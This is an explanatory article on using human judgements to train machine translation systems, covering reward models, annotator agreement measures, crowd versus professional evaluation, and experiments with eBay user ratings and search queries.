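# Non-Expert Human Judgements as a Training Signal, and How Annotator Expertise Changes Which Feedback Is Useful

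## What does it mean to train a model on human judgements?

Training a model on human judgements means having people assess its outputs and using their assessments to change it. These methods suit tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result. A program that plays Go can learn from wins and losses, but a German sentence has many correct English translations, and two competent readers may rank them differently. Chatbot answers are hard to score for the same reason, and chatbot developers call their version of the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

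Many of the people who supply the judgements have no training in the task. Some rate batches of outputs on an online platform for a small payment per item, and others are customers who leave a star rating. Machine translation is a good field for studying whether developers can use such judgements and when they have to pay an expert, because end users, crowd workers, bilingual speakers and professional translators have all judged its output.

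A translation system normally learns from reference translations, which are written by people. Training raises the probability that the system assigns to these references. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020) points out that references are expensive and require a lot of expertise to produce. The large existing collections come from places like parliaments and news sites, and their style and topics may be very different from what a user wants translated. Developers can use human judgements of the system's own output to adapt it without commissioning new references.

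### The training loop on one sentence

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran the whole procedure on a small scale. They wanted a general German–English translation system to do better on TED talks. One speaker in their data says "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag". The verb *halten* can mean to hold or to consider, but with a talk as its object it means to give. The two systems they used produced "I thought my usual talk" and "I gave my usual talk".

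Sixteen university students then rated 800 of the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and another fourteen compared the same translations in pairs. Every student who compared the two versions of this sentence preferred the one with "gave".

The students had judged only 800 translations, while the general system had been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. During further training, the system also produces new translations that no student has seen. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, a reward model (called a "reward estimator" in older translation papers), to predict the judgement a person would give. It takes a source sentence and its translation and outputs a single number. For the five-point ratings, they first standardised each student's scores to make harsh and lenient raters comparable, then averaged the scores across students and rescaled the result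 to run from 0 to 1. They trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and that average. To keep it from memorising such a small set, they mixed in 90,000 other translations with automatically computed scores.

In the last stage the translation system produces several translations of each source sentence, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring translations more probable. The basic update is

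$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y* is a translation the system has produced, and *p* is the probability it assigns to that translation. The symbol θ stands for the system's adjustable parameters, γ for the step size, *r*(*y*) for the reward model's score, and *r̄* for the running average of recent scores. Suppose the average is 0.5, and the reward model gives "I gave my usual talk" 0.8 and "I thought my usual talk" 0.3. The differences are +0.3 and −0.2, so the update makes the "gave" version more likely and the "thought" version less likely. The system isn't told which word was wrong and has to learn that from many such updates.

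Kreutzer and colleagues measured the result in BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a human reference translation. The general system scored 27.0 on TED talks. Training directly on the 800 rated translations raised the score to 27.5, and training through the reward model raised it to 28.1. The reward model helped because it could score translations beyond the original 800. But reward models are unreliable on outputs unlike those they learned from, so the researchers kept the system close to its most likely translations.

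### Who judges, and in what form

The students in that experiment were fluent in both languages but, unlike professional translators, had no training in translation. Crowd workers do paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without any training in the subject, and may not know the source language. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) used 7,200 sentences for which Mechanical Turk workers had compared a system's translation with a reference in the same language, a task that requires no knowledge of the source language. End users need the translation for a purpose of their own and react to it in passing. They know much less about translation than professionals do, but Kreutzer argues that they can still tell whether a text makes sense, whether a word is obviously out of place,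 and whether the translation gave them what they needed.

Any of these people can give a judgement in several forms. The table shows each form for "I thought my usual talk". The rating and severity are invented for illustration.

| Feedback format | What the annotator does | On the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores one output on a scale | 2 out of 5 |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two outputs | "I gave my usual talk" is better |
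| Error marking | Highlights wrong words without correcting them | Highlights "thought" |
| Error category | Names the type of a marked error | "thought" is a mistranslation |
| Correction, or post-edit | Repairs the output | Changes "thought" to "gave" |

Two annotation schemes combine these formats. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark errors and give each one a category and a severity, such as "major". In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors and their severities but not their categories, and also give an overall score.

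The types of feedback further down the table provide more information and usually require more skill from the annotator. An annotator could give a rating of 2 for many reasons. Highlighting "thought" shows where the problem is, and post-editing corrects it.

### From preferences to scores

A reward model can learn from ratings directly, since a rating is already a number. A preference has no number attached. Developers bridge the gap with a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is also the standard basis for reward models in chatbot training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The idea is that every output has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. If the reward model gives two outputs the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers output 1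 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If "I gave my usual talk" scores 1.5 and "I thought my usual talk" scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, that a person prefers the first sentence. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference affects the result, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73.

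Training adjusts the reward model's scores to minimise the total penalty across all recorded preferences. The penalty for each preference is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose "gave" and 1.31 if the annotator chose "thought". If nine annotators in ten prefer "gave", the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives "gave" a probability of 0.9.

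The formula is convenient, but it relies on several assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures quality, only the difference between scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others, with no annotator effects. It adds that real preferences often violate these conditions. The assumption about annotators matters most where expertise varies, because the formula has no term for who made the choice. It gives equal weight to a professional translator's considered preference, a distracted customer's tap, and a preference that someone recorded the wrong way round.

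### Why developers want ratings

Researchers use the term *bandit feedback* for a score given only to the one output shown. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever paid and nothing about the others. Similarly, the score indicates how good a system's translation was, but not where the mistakes are or what a correct version looks like. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a sentence of twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, and the system receives a score for only one. A reference translation is far more informative. For Kreutzer and colleagues, training on reference translations of TED talks would have raised the score by up to 7 BLEU points, while their small set of ratings raised it by 1.1.

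Ratings are attractive because they are cheaper to collect than translations. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and charges less than a professional who starts from scratch. End users provide ratings almost for free. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a Facebook interface that shows a German post about a storm translated as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" above a row of five stars. They also hope that ratings could help with languages that have few reference translations. Post-edits carry more information, but Kreutzer treats them as work for professionals, which limits how many a developer can collect. Developers who use bandit feedback are therefore counting on quantity to make up for how little information each judgement contains.

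Companies with a live product mostly log user ratings and train on them later, when the system in training may differ from the one users rated. The developers then have to estimate how users would have rated translations they never saw, which gets harder the more the two systems differ.

### Measuring agreement

Cheap judgements are worth collecting only if they carry information about quality. A common first check is reliability, or whether the judgements repeat. Researchers measure it within one annotator, who judges the same item twice, and between annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues measured both. They repeated 200 of the 800 translations in a separate block to see how often a student agreed with their own earlier judgement.

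Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer, is badly misleading when most answers are alike. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives an example from biology in which annotators searched a text of over 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that record the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text. Marking errors in translations has the same problem, because most words in a decent translation are fine and two people who highlight entirely different errors will still agree on nearly all the words.

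The remedy is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random, in the proportions that he or she actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work it through for two people who sorted 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information:

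| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so *A*ₒ is 0.70. Annotator A used "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The drop from raw agreement to kappa is steeper when both annotators use one label for most items. If both label 95% of items "statement", chance agreement is 90.5%, and an observed 90% gives a kappa of about −0.05.

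Chance correction makes figures from different studies more comparable, but only in part. Cohen's kappa still moves with how common each label is, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions against comparing values across studies at all. It also covers just two annotators, and in its plain form it counts every disagreement as equally bad, which is wrong for ratings: 4 against 5 is a quibble, 1 against 5 is not. Krippendorff's alpha deals with both. Its formula is

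$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with *D*ₒ the observed and *D*ₑ the expected disagreement, and each disagreement weighted by distance. On a numerical scale the usual weight is the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts 1 and 1 against 5 counts 16. Alpha takes any number of annotators and tolerates gaps in the data. By convention, Artstein reports, computational linguists accept values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes settle for a little less. Judgements of translation quality often fall well short of that.

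A good overall agreement value can hide poor agreement on part of the data. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.79 over all the replies and also 0.79 for those in which the character tried to answer the question. For evasive replies, which made up about half the data, it was 0.10, close to chance. The annotators could tell answers from evasions, and that was enough to raise the overall value. Something similar could easily happen with translations. People may agree on which ones are garbled but disagree almost at random about the good ones, which a developer needs ranked once the system has improved.

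### Agreement and correctness

Validity is the degree to which a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Judgements can be reliable without being valid. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, who leave the facts in doubt if they contradict each other but may also agree only because they share a prejudice. Suppose a system translated the TED speaker's words as "I cancelled my usual talk", which reverses their meaning. Ten annotators who read only English would find nothing wrong with the translation, and they might all agree on a score of 5 out of 5.

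Low reliability, on the other hand, need not make judgements useless for training. It depends on the kind of error. Think of a rating as a sum:

rating = true quality + error the annotators share + error of this one judgement

The last term is random error, such as a slip of the finger or a bad mood. It varies in direction from one judgement to the next, so averaging more ratings reduces it. In the Mechanical Turk data, a translation with an average rating of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from an individual worker. The curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted gives a standard deviation of about 33 points at that average. A single rating is therefore unreliable, but the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard error of 33/√25, or under 7 points, and the average of 100 has a standard error of about 3.

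Averaging does not remove the systematic error that annotators share. Nguyen and colleagues treated the workers' average as the truth when they measured this scatter, which was reasonable for their purpose but hides any shared error. They therefore modelled the gap between non-experts and experts separately, as a skew in the ratings. If a hundred more readers without German rated "I cancelled my usual talk", they would add a hundred more fives. A reward model trained on enough of these ratings would give high scores to fluent mistranslations, and the translation system would learn to produce more of them.

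## Do crowd workers and professional translators judge translations alike?

The earliest comparisons were encouraging. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared Mechanical Turk workers' labels for English text with existing expert labels on five tasks: recognising emotion, rating word similarity, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ordering events in time, and identifying the sense of a word in context. The workers agreed closely with the experts on all five, and pooled labels from several workers were often as good as an expert's.

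A year later, Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, tried the same with translation. WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly campaign in which research groups submit systems and people judge the output. For $10, Callison-Burch had Mechanical Turk workers recreate judgements from the 2008 campaign several times. The workers' combined answers agreed closely with the original judgements.

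Neither result shows that crowd workers judge like professional translators. The tasks in the first study mostly require knowledge that any attentive reader of English has. The "experts" in the second study were researchers who build translation systems, and Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, count them as non-experts too. In WMT's 2013 campaign, the crowd workers agreed with each other much less than the researchers did.

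Translation systems in 2008 also made cruder mistakes than later ones. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, argue that inexperienced raters can provide a useful signal when translations are poor, but that noise or bias may obscure it as translations improve. Pooling ratings from several people reduces the noise but does not remove a bias they share.

### Crowd workers accept more

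In 2017, Sheila Castilho and colleagues compared crowd workers with professionals for a European project that translated online courses from English into eleven languages. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017) describe the set-up in *Recent Developments*. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower corrected a machine translation before seeing questions about its fluency (how naturally it reads) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps), so that the questions would not influence their corrections. The project planned for professionals to evaluate 5–10% of the material. Both groups had instructions to fix grammar, meaning and spelling but leave style alone.

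Toral and colleagues report that the crowd workers gave higher fluency and adequacy scores than the professionals in all eleven languages and did very little editing. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) repeat the 2017 study's explanation that people without knowledge of translation may miss subtle differences and tend to accept translations that are hard to repair.

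The scores are better evidence for this than the lack of editing. Some workers changed nothing but gave the translation a low score, so they had seen a problem and left it alone. Others submitted blank text, random symbols or Google Translate output, until the organisers displayed the source text as an image to stop them copying it. People paid per task have a reason to edit as little as possible, whatever they notice. But they might also click a high score for the same reason, so the results don't separate poor judgement from low effort.

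### Re-testing "human parity"

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. They had asked bilingual crowd workers to score single sentences, in random order, from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no significant difference between the system's scores and those of human translations, which is easier to reach when the raters are worse at telling translations apart.

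Toral and colleagues repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology who had no training in translation. Each evaluator saw a Chinese sentence with its neighbouring sentences and ranked a human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. A statistical method called TrueSkill was then used to turn the rankings into one score per translator or system. For texts originally written in Chinese, the scores based on the professionals' rankings were 2.25 for the human translations, 1.20 for Microsoft and −3.46 for Google. Those based on the non-experts' rankings were 1.32, 0.94 and −2.27, and the difference between the human and Microsoft scores was not significant.

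Noisier judgements would shrink all the gaps by roughly the same proportion. Here the non-experts' gap between Microsoft and Google was about 69% of the professionals', but their gap between the human translations and Microsoft was only 37%. The non-experts seem to have had particular trouble telling two good translations apart. However, TrueSkill scores are hard to interpret, and these come from five people.

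The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 on the 18 documents that all five people finished. On the full set of 49, which only two of the non-experts completed, kappa was 0.27 for the professionals and 0.20 for the non-experts. All of these values are far below the 0.8 that computational linguists prefer.

Native language may explain part of the difference. All three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) suggests that native speakers of the source language may judge machine translations more leniently because these follow the source wording more literally.

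The choice of test sentences also accounted for at least part of the apparent parity. About half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally English, and people had translated them into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's data using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers' scores significantly favoured the human translations. So a large number of crowd ratings could reveal the difference between human and machine translations once the test was fair.

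Even professional translators can miss errors if they see too little of the text. Läubli and colleagues recruited professionals with nearly 14 years' experience on average and asked them which of two translations better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On isolated sentences, the professionals chose the human version 86 times and the machine version 103 times, not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times out of 178, a significant preference. Some errors only show up across sentences. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

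The non-experts in the first experiment saw the neighbouring sentences and still found no significant difference, and in the second, professionals who saw no context found none either. The two teams pooled their work in a 2020 paper, but its rater comparison is the same five-person experiment, not a replication. The paper also adds new analysis of the translations themselves. One author, a native speaker of both languages, checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. These counts support the professionals' preference with more concrete evidence than a ranking.

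*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) then re-tested three results from WMT's 2019 campaign. In the official results, a Facebook system beat the human translation from English to German and tied with it from English to Russian and from German to English. Crowd workers made about two-thirds of the judgements behind these results, and researchers made the rest. Toral asked translators and bilingual non-translators to compare the outputs on about 300 sentences per direction. The table also includes the 2018 Chinese–English experiment.

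| Direction | Translators preferred | Non-translators preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Human | Neither, significantly |
| English to German | Neither, significantly | Neither, significantly |
| English to Russian | Human | Human |
| German to English | Human | Machine (one person) |

The difference between the groups is much less consistent than the Chinese–English result suggests. For Russian, non-translators chose the human version 45.5% of the time and the machine's 35.8%, a slightly wider margin than the translators'. For German to English, the single non-translator preferred the machine by 66% to 19%, while the two translators preferred the human version by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%. This disagreement is striking, but it involves only one non-translator. The parity claim for English to German held in the re-test, which Toral thinks may be related to the quality of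 the human translation.

### How MQM scores a sentence

Rankings and ratings let annotators decide what to base their judgements on, so Freitag and colleagues adapted MQM to base the score on specific errors. Annotators read a document in order, alongside its source, and highlight each error as precisely as possible. They assign it a category, such as "accuracy/mistranslation" or "fluency/grammar". A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead. Annotators can also mark a purely personal preference as neutral, which does not lower the score.

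The score is the weighted sum of the errors, so lower is better:

$$\text{score} = 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{minor punctuation}}$$

Here each *n* is a number of errors, and minor punctuation errors count only in the last term. Annotators mark at most the five worst errors in each segment, which is usually one sentence, so individual errors can add up to at most 25. If a segment is too garbled for annotators to pick out individual errors, they mark the whole segment as a "non-translation", which also scores 25.

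Läubli and colleagues discuss a sentence from Microsoft's system that begins "In the current more mainstream point of view" and continues "the introduction of sweet potato has three main lines". The Chinese source means that sweet potatoes arrived by three main routes. The following scores are invented. One annotator marks "lines" as a major mistranslation (5 points) and "point of view", which should be plural, as a minor grammar error (1 point), for a total of 6. A second annotator marks the same two errors and adds a minor one for "sweet potato" in the singular, for a total of 7. A third thinks that readers will work out what "lines" means and calls both errors minor, for a total of 2. The segment's score is the average, 5. The annotators nearly agree on where the errors are, and most of the spread in their totals comes from how severely they rate "lines".

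The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues chose 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and a clear separation of the systems. The exact value probably matters little, since major errors alone produce almost the same ranking as the full score.

### The same translations, crowd and professional

The researchers re-evaluated outputs from WMT's 2020 campaign: 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They chose ten "systems" for each direction, a few of which were really human translations. Six professional translators per direction applied MQM. Another six rated the same outputs from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and crowd workers used the same scale. The ratings of the last two groups are therefore directly comparable. These are the averages for English to German:

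| System | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human-P (paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 5.02 | 3.68 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 5.06 | 3.77 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 5.00 | 3.65 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 4.95 | 3.60 | 2.48 |
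| Online-A | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' average scores range from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The two groups differ by only 0.15 points on Human-B, the best translation, but by 1.53 on Online-A, so the crowd workers are more generous mainly to the weaker systems.

The crowd averages rank the ten systems better than their narrow range suggests. They put 41 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as MQM, and the professionals' ratings match MQM on 44. The crowd averages are a decent guide for someone who only wants to know which German system is better.

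The crowd ratings go wrong on Human-P, an existing human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Professionals ranked it third, 0.37 points above the best machine system, while the crowd ranked it fifth, 0.07 points below the same system. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

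The crowd ratings were much less useful for Chinese to English. They agreed with MQM on only 27 of the 45 pairs, where about 22 would be expected by chance. The crowd ranked a machine translation first, ahead of both human translations, one of which it placed seventh. The professionals' ratings matched the MQM order except for one tie.

WMT's official Chinese–English results, also based on crowd workers' ratings, correlated negatively with MQM. They ranked the only human translation they included last of nine, while MQM ranked it above every machine translation. Many automatic metrics came closer to the MQM ranking than the official human scores did.

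### How much of this is expertise?

Apart from the difference in training, each segment received one crowd rating but three professional ones, so the crowd averages contain more random error. This could explain some of the difference between the two groups' rankings for Chinese to English, where eight of the ten crowd averages lie within 0.12 points of each other. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages over 2,000 segments has a standard error of about 0.03, or more if individual workers are consistently harsh or lenient.

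Extra random error would not make the German range four times narrower, though, because it leaves the expected averages unchanged. The range would narrow if workers barely read the text and clicked 5 every time, or if they read carefully but missed the errors.

The way the researchers assigned the work also favored the professionals. Each professional rated all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh rater was harsh on every system. The researchers' simulations show that comparisons between systems are more accurate when the same people rate the same segments. The English-to-German ratings came from 276 crowd workers and six professionals.

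The official Chinese–English evaluation differed in a more basic way, because the crowd workers compared each output with an English reference translation rather than the Chinese source. This method may penalise a good translation for wording things differently from the reference. Toral found signs of this in the German–English results of 2019. The human translation being tested shared less wording with the reference than Facebook's output did (BLEU scores of 21.9 and 35.9). But the two translators in his re-test preferred the human translation to the reference, so the original raters had been judging it against a worse translation. The negative correlation for Chinese to English is therefore poor evidence about crowd workers as such, and the ratings on the shared 0–6 scale are a fairer test.

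WMT's official English–German evaluation used a mix of researchers and translators, who did see the source, and their standardised scores put Human-P tenth out of ten. Evidently, crowd workers are not the only raters who prefer literal wording. Freitag and colleagues think MQM counteracts this preference, because an annotator who dislikes a free translation has to highlight an actual error before it loses any points.

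The comparison is also somewhat circular, since it uses professionals' MQM scores to establish that professionals rate better. The two professional groups had no members in common, but they presumably share training and habits. The case for their judgement rests partly on knowing that the human translations came from people paid to do the job properly, and partly on the highlighted errors, which anyone who knows both languages can check.

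### What non-experts miss

In the MQM annotations, accuracy errors account for about two-thirds of the score gap between human and machine translations from English to German, and fluency errors for about a tenth. From Chinese to English, accuracy errors account for over 70% of the gap and fluency errors for about 3%. Mistranslated words and phrases are the largest error category in both language pairs. A rater who goes mainly by how smoothly a sentence reads would therefore miss most of the difference.

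That fits the pattern of generous scores for weak systems, but the evidence is indirect. No crowd worker in the study marked errors, so nobody knows which ones they overlooked. The individual sentences that Toral and colleagues discuss are suggestive at best. In one, the human translator turned a line about a loft getting a cosy makeover into "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design", which omits the loft. Both professionals and two of the three non-experts ranked it below Microsoft's version, while the third non-expert called it a tie. Such tolerance helps any flawed translation, whether a human or a machine produced it.

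When Läubli and colleagues showed professionals only the English, the professionals preferred the human version even in single sentences, by 106 choices to 66. This surprised the researchers, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural systems. Professionals can evidently notice problems in machine prose without looking at the source. The experiment did not test whether crowd workers can too.

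All these systems date from 2017 to 2020, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about newer ones. Läubli and colleagues note that by 2019 WMT had changed its procedure to use only texts originally written in the source language and to give raters access to the surrounding document. It still used crowd workers and researchers rather than translators. Better systems make fewer and subtler errors, which should make expertise more valuable, but they could also become so good that professionals struggle to judge them too.

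Ranking systems reliably also takes many professional judgements. The six MQM annotators for Chinese to English varied considerably in severity, with average scores from 3.5 to 6.3. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reaching a 0.9 correlation with their full ranking takes about 950 annotated segments per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. According to the MQM guidelines, annotation by three annotators costs roughly a dollar per segment in total, so a campaign with ten systems can easily cost thousands of dollars.

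Training a reward model on such judgements is harder than ranking systems with them, because a ranking averages over hundreds or thousands of segments, while a reward model has to learn which individual translations are good. Even the two professional groups often disagreed about individual translations. Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of scores put pairs in the same order, was about 0.5 between the 0–6 ratings and MQM scores for single segments. If there are no ties, that means they agreed on three pairs in four.

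## Can feedback from ordinary users improve a model?

A popular product has millions of end users, and some of their feedback is *explicit*, or given on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Companies also record behaviour such as clicks and purchases as *implicit* feedback. Chatbot users also reply, which shoppers rarely do, and their next message often reveals what was wrong with the last answer. Researchers usually call these replies implicit too, although they can contain much more detail than a click.

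### Star ratings on eBay

The shopping site eBay translated English product titles into Spanish and invited visitors to rate the translations. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used these ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, which they describe as the first real-world test of training a neural translation system on user feedback. Visitors who hovered over a title saw the English original and were asked to rate the translation out of five stars, but eBay didn't explain what the stars meant. The data contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and 58% of the titles had an average of five stars.

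To check the ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual annotators, whom the paper calls "experts" in quotation marks, to rate 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (Spearman's rank correlation was −0.05). But the experts also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.12. This kappa doesn't account for how far apart two ratings are, so it may understate their agreement. Even so, inconsistent expert ratings would lower the correlation with users, even if the users had rated carefully.

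Another three annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they agreed with 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The researchers had balanced the sample across ratings, so agreement would probably be higher on the full data, where most ratings are five stars.

The experts weren't always right. One title advertises bush beans in three colours, including the varieties Purple King and Green Top Crop. The translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple beans to the green ones. Users gave the translation an average of 1.0, the experts gave it 4.66, and the second group of annotators rejected the users' rating. But the experts were supposed to give a 4 or 5 only to translations that contain all the information in the original, so the users'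 rating seems more accurate.

Most of the titles were strings of keywords, so it is hard to decide what a good translation would be. Kreutzer and colleagues also point out that users may have been rating something else, such as the photograph, the product or how well their purchase went, and that some may have given false ratings on purpose. A follow-up study avoided many of these distractions by recruiting raters for the job.

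### Training on the stars

The system the researchers wanted to improve had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, including parliamentary debates and film subtitles, but no product titles. Users had rated the output of a different system, the one running on eBay's site, so the researchers had to train from logs. One of their methods uses the ratings directly as rewards and maximises

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\Delta_h-\bar\Delta\big)\,\bar p_\theta(y_h\mid x_h)$$

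Here *H* is the number of logged translations, Δₕ is the rating of translation *yₕ* on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ̄ is the running average of the ratings. The last factor is the probability that the new system assigns to the translation, divided by the total for all translations in the same small batch. Because of this division, the system can't improve its result by making every logged translation more probable, so it has to favour those with above-average ratings.

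This training gave a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below the earlier 28.38. The researchers then shuffled the star ratings, so that each translation had a rating meant for another title, and trained again. The score was still 28.19, so for this purpose the real ratings were no better than random ones.

The method itself worked in a simulation with 62,162 titles, in which the researchers replaced the stars with automatic scores for overlap with a reference translation. Training on these scores raised BLEU to 30.19, while training on shuffled scores left it at 28.20. The simulation was easier in one respect, because the logged translations came from the same system being trained.

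Using a reward model didn't make the star ratings an effective training signal. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the real ratings of titles it hadn't seen, compared with 0.88 for the simulated scores. Training with it increased the predicted user rating but left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41, because the reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

Much larger gains came from treating eBay's logged translations as if they were human references:

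| Further training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Shuffled star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations as references | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations as references | 34.35 |
| Equally large random selection as references | 34.16 |

Training on only the translations that users rated five stars improved the new system by six points. A random selection did about as well, and training on all the translations did best, though the differences among the three were not significant. The new system had improved by imitating another system that could already translate product titles, but without the random selection, the gain could easily have been credited to the users' ratings.

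### Learning from shoppers' own words

The implicit signal came from eBay's search box. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the site stored the query, the English title and its Spanish translation. The researchers removed cases where the query was the same in both languages or had almost no words in common with the English title. They kept 164,065 examples, 15% of the original set.

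They then checked whether the translated title contained the shopper's own words. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The title on the results page used "bicicleta" but translated "lock" as "cerradura", which usually means a door lock. The title contained one of the two query words, so its query recall was 0.5.

The information about translation quality comes from the words the shopper typed earlier, so the shopper doesn't have to judge anything. The click only suggests that the product was relevant. Shoppers know what to call the thing they want to buy, even if most couldn't explain what makes a good translation. The signal also applies to individual words, so training could reward "candado" without rewarding the rest of the title.

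A system could get a perfect score on this reward by producing only the query words, and Kreutzer and colleagues note that theirs would have learned to do so if trained on the reward alone. They combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations, which kept the rest of the title in the output.

Query recall rose from 45.96 to 68.12, but most of this gain also came from the logged translations. Training on them without the query words raised recall to 63.21. Adding the query words raised it by about 5 more points, but raised BLEU only from 34.39 to 34.52. Still, only the version trained with the query words exceeded the 65.33 recall of eBay's production system, so it had learned something it couldn't have copied from that system.

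The original system translated "drill" as "perforadora", while the new one used "taladro", the word in one of the reference translations. For a set of makeup brushes, the original system produced "galletas de maquillaje", or makeup biscuits, while the new one used "brochas", the word shoppers used. In the same title, however, the new system translated the cosmetic foundation as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. None of the recorded queries for that title mentioned foundation, so the reward did nothing to prevent this mistake.

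### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

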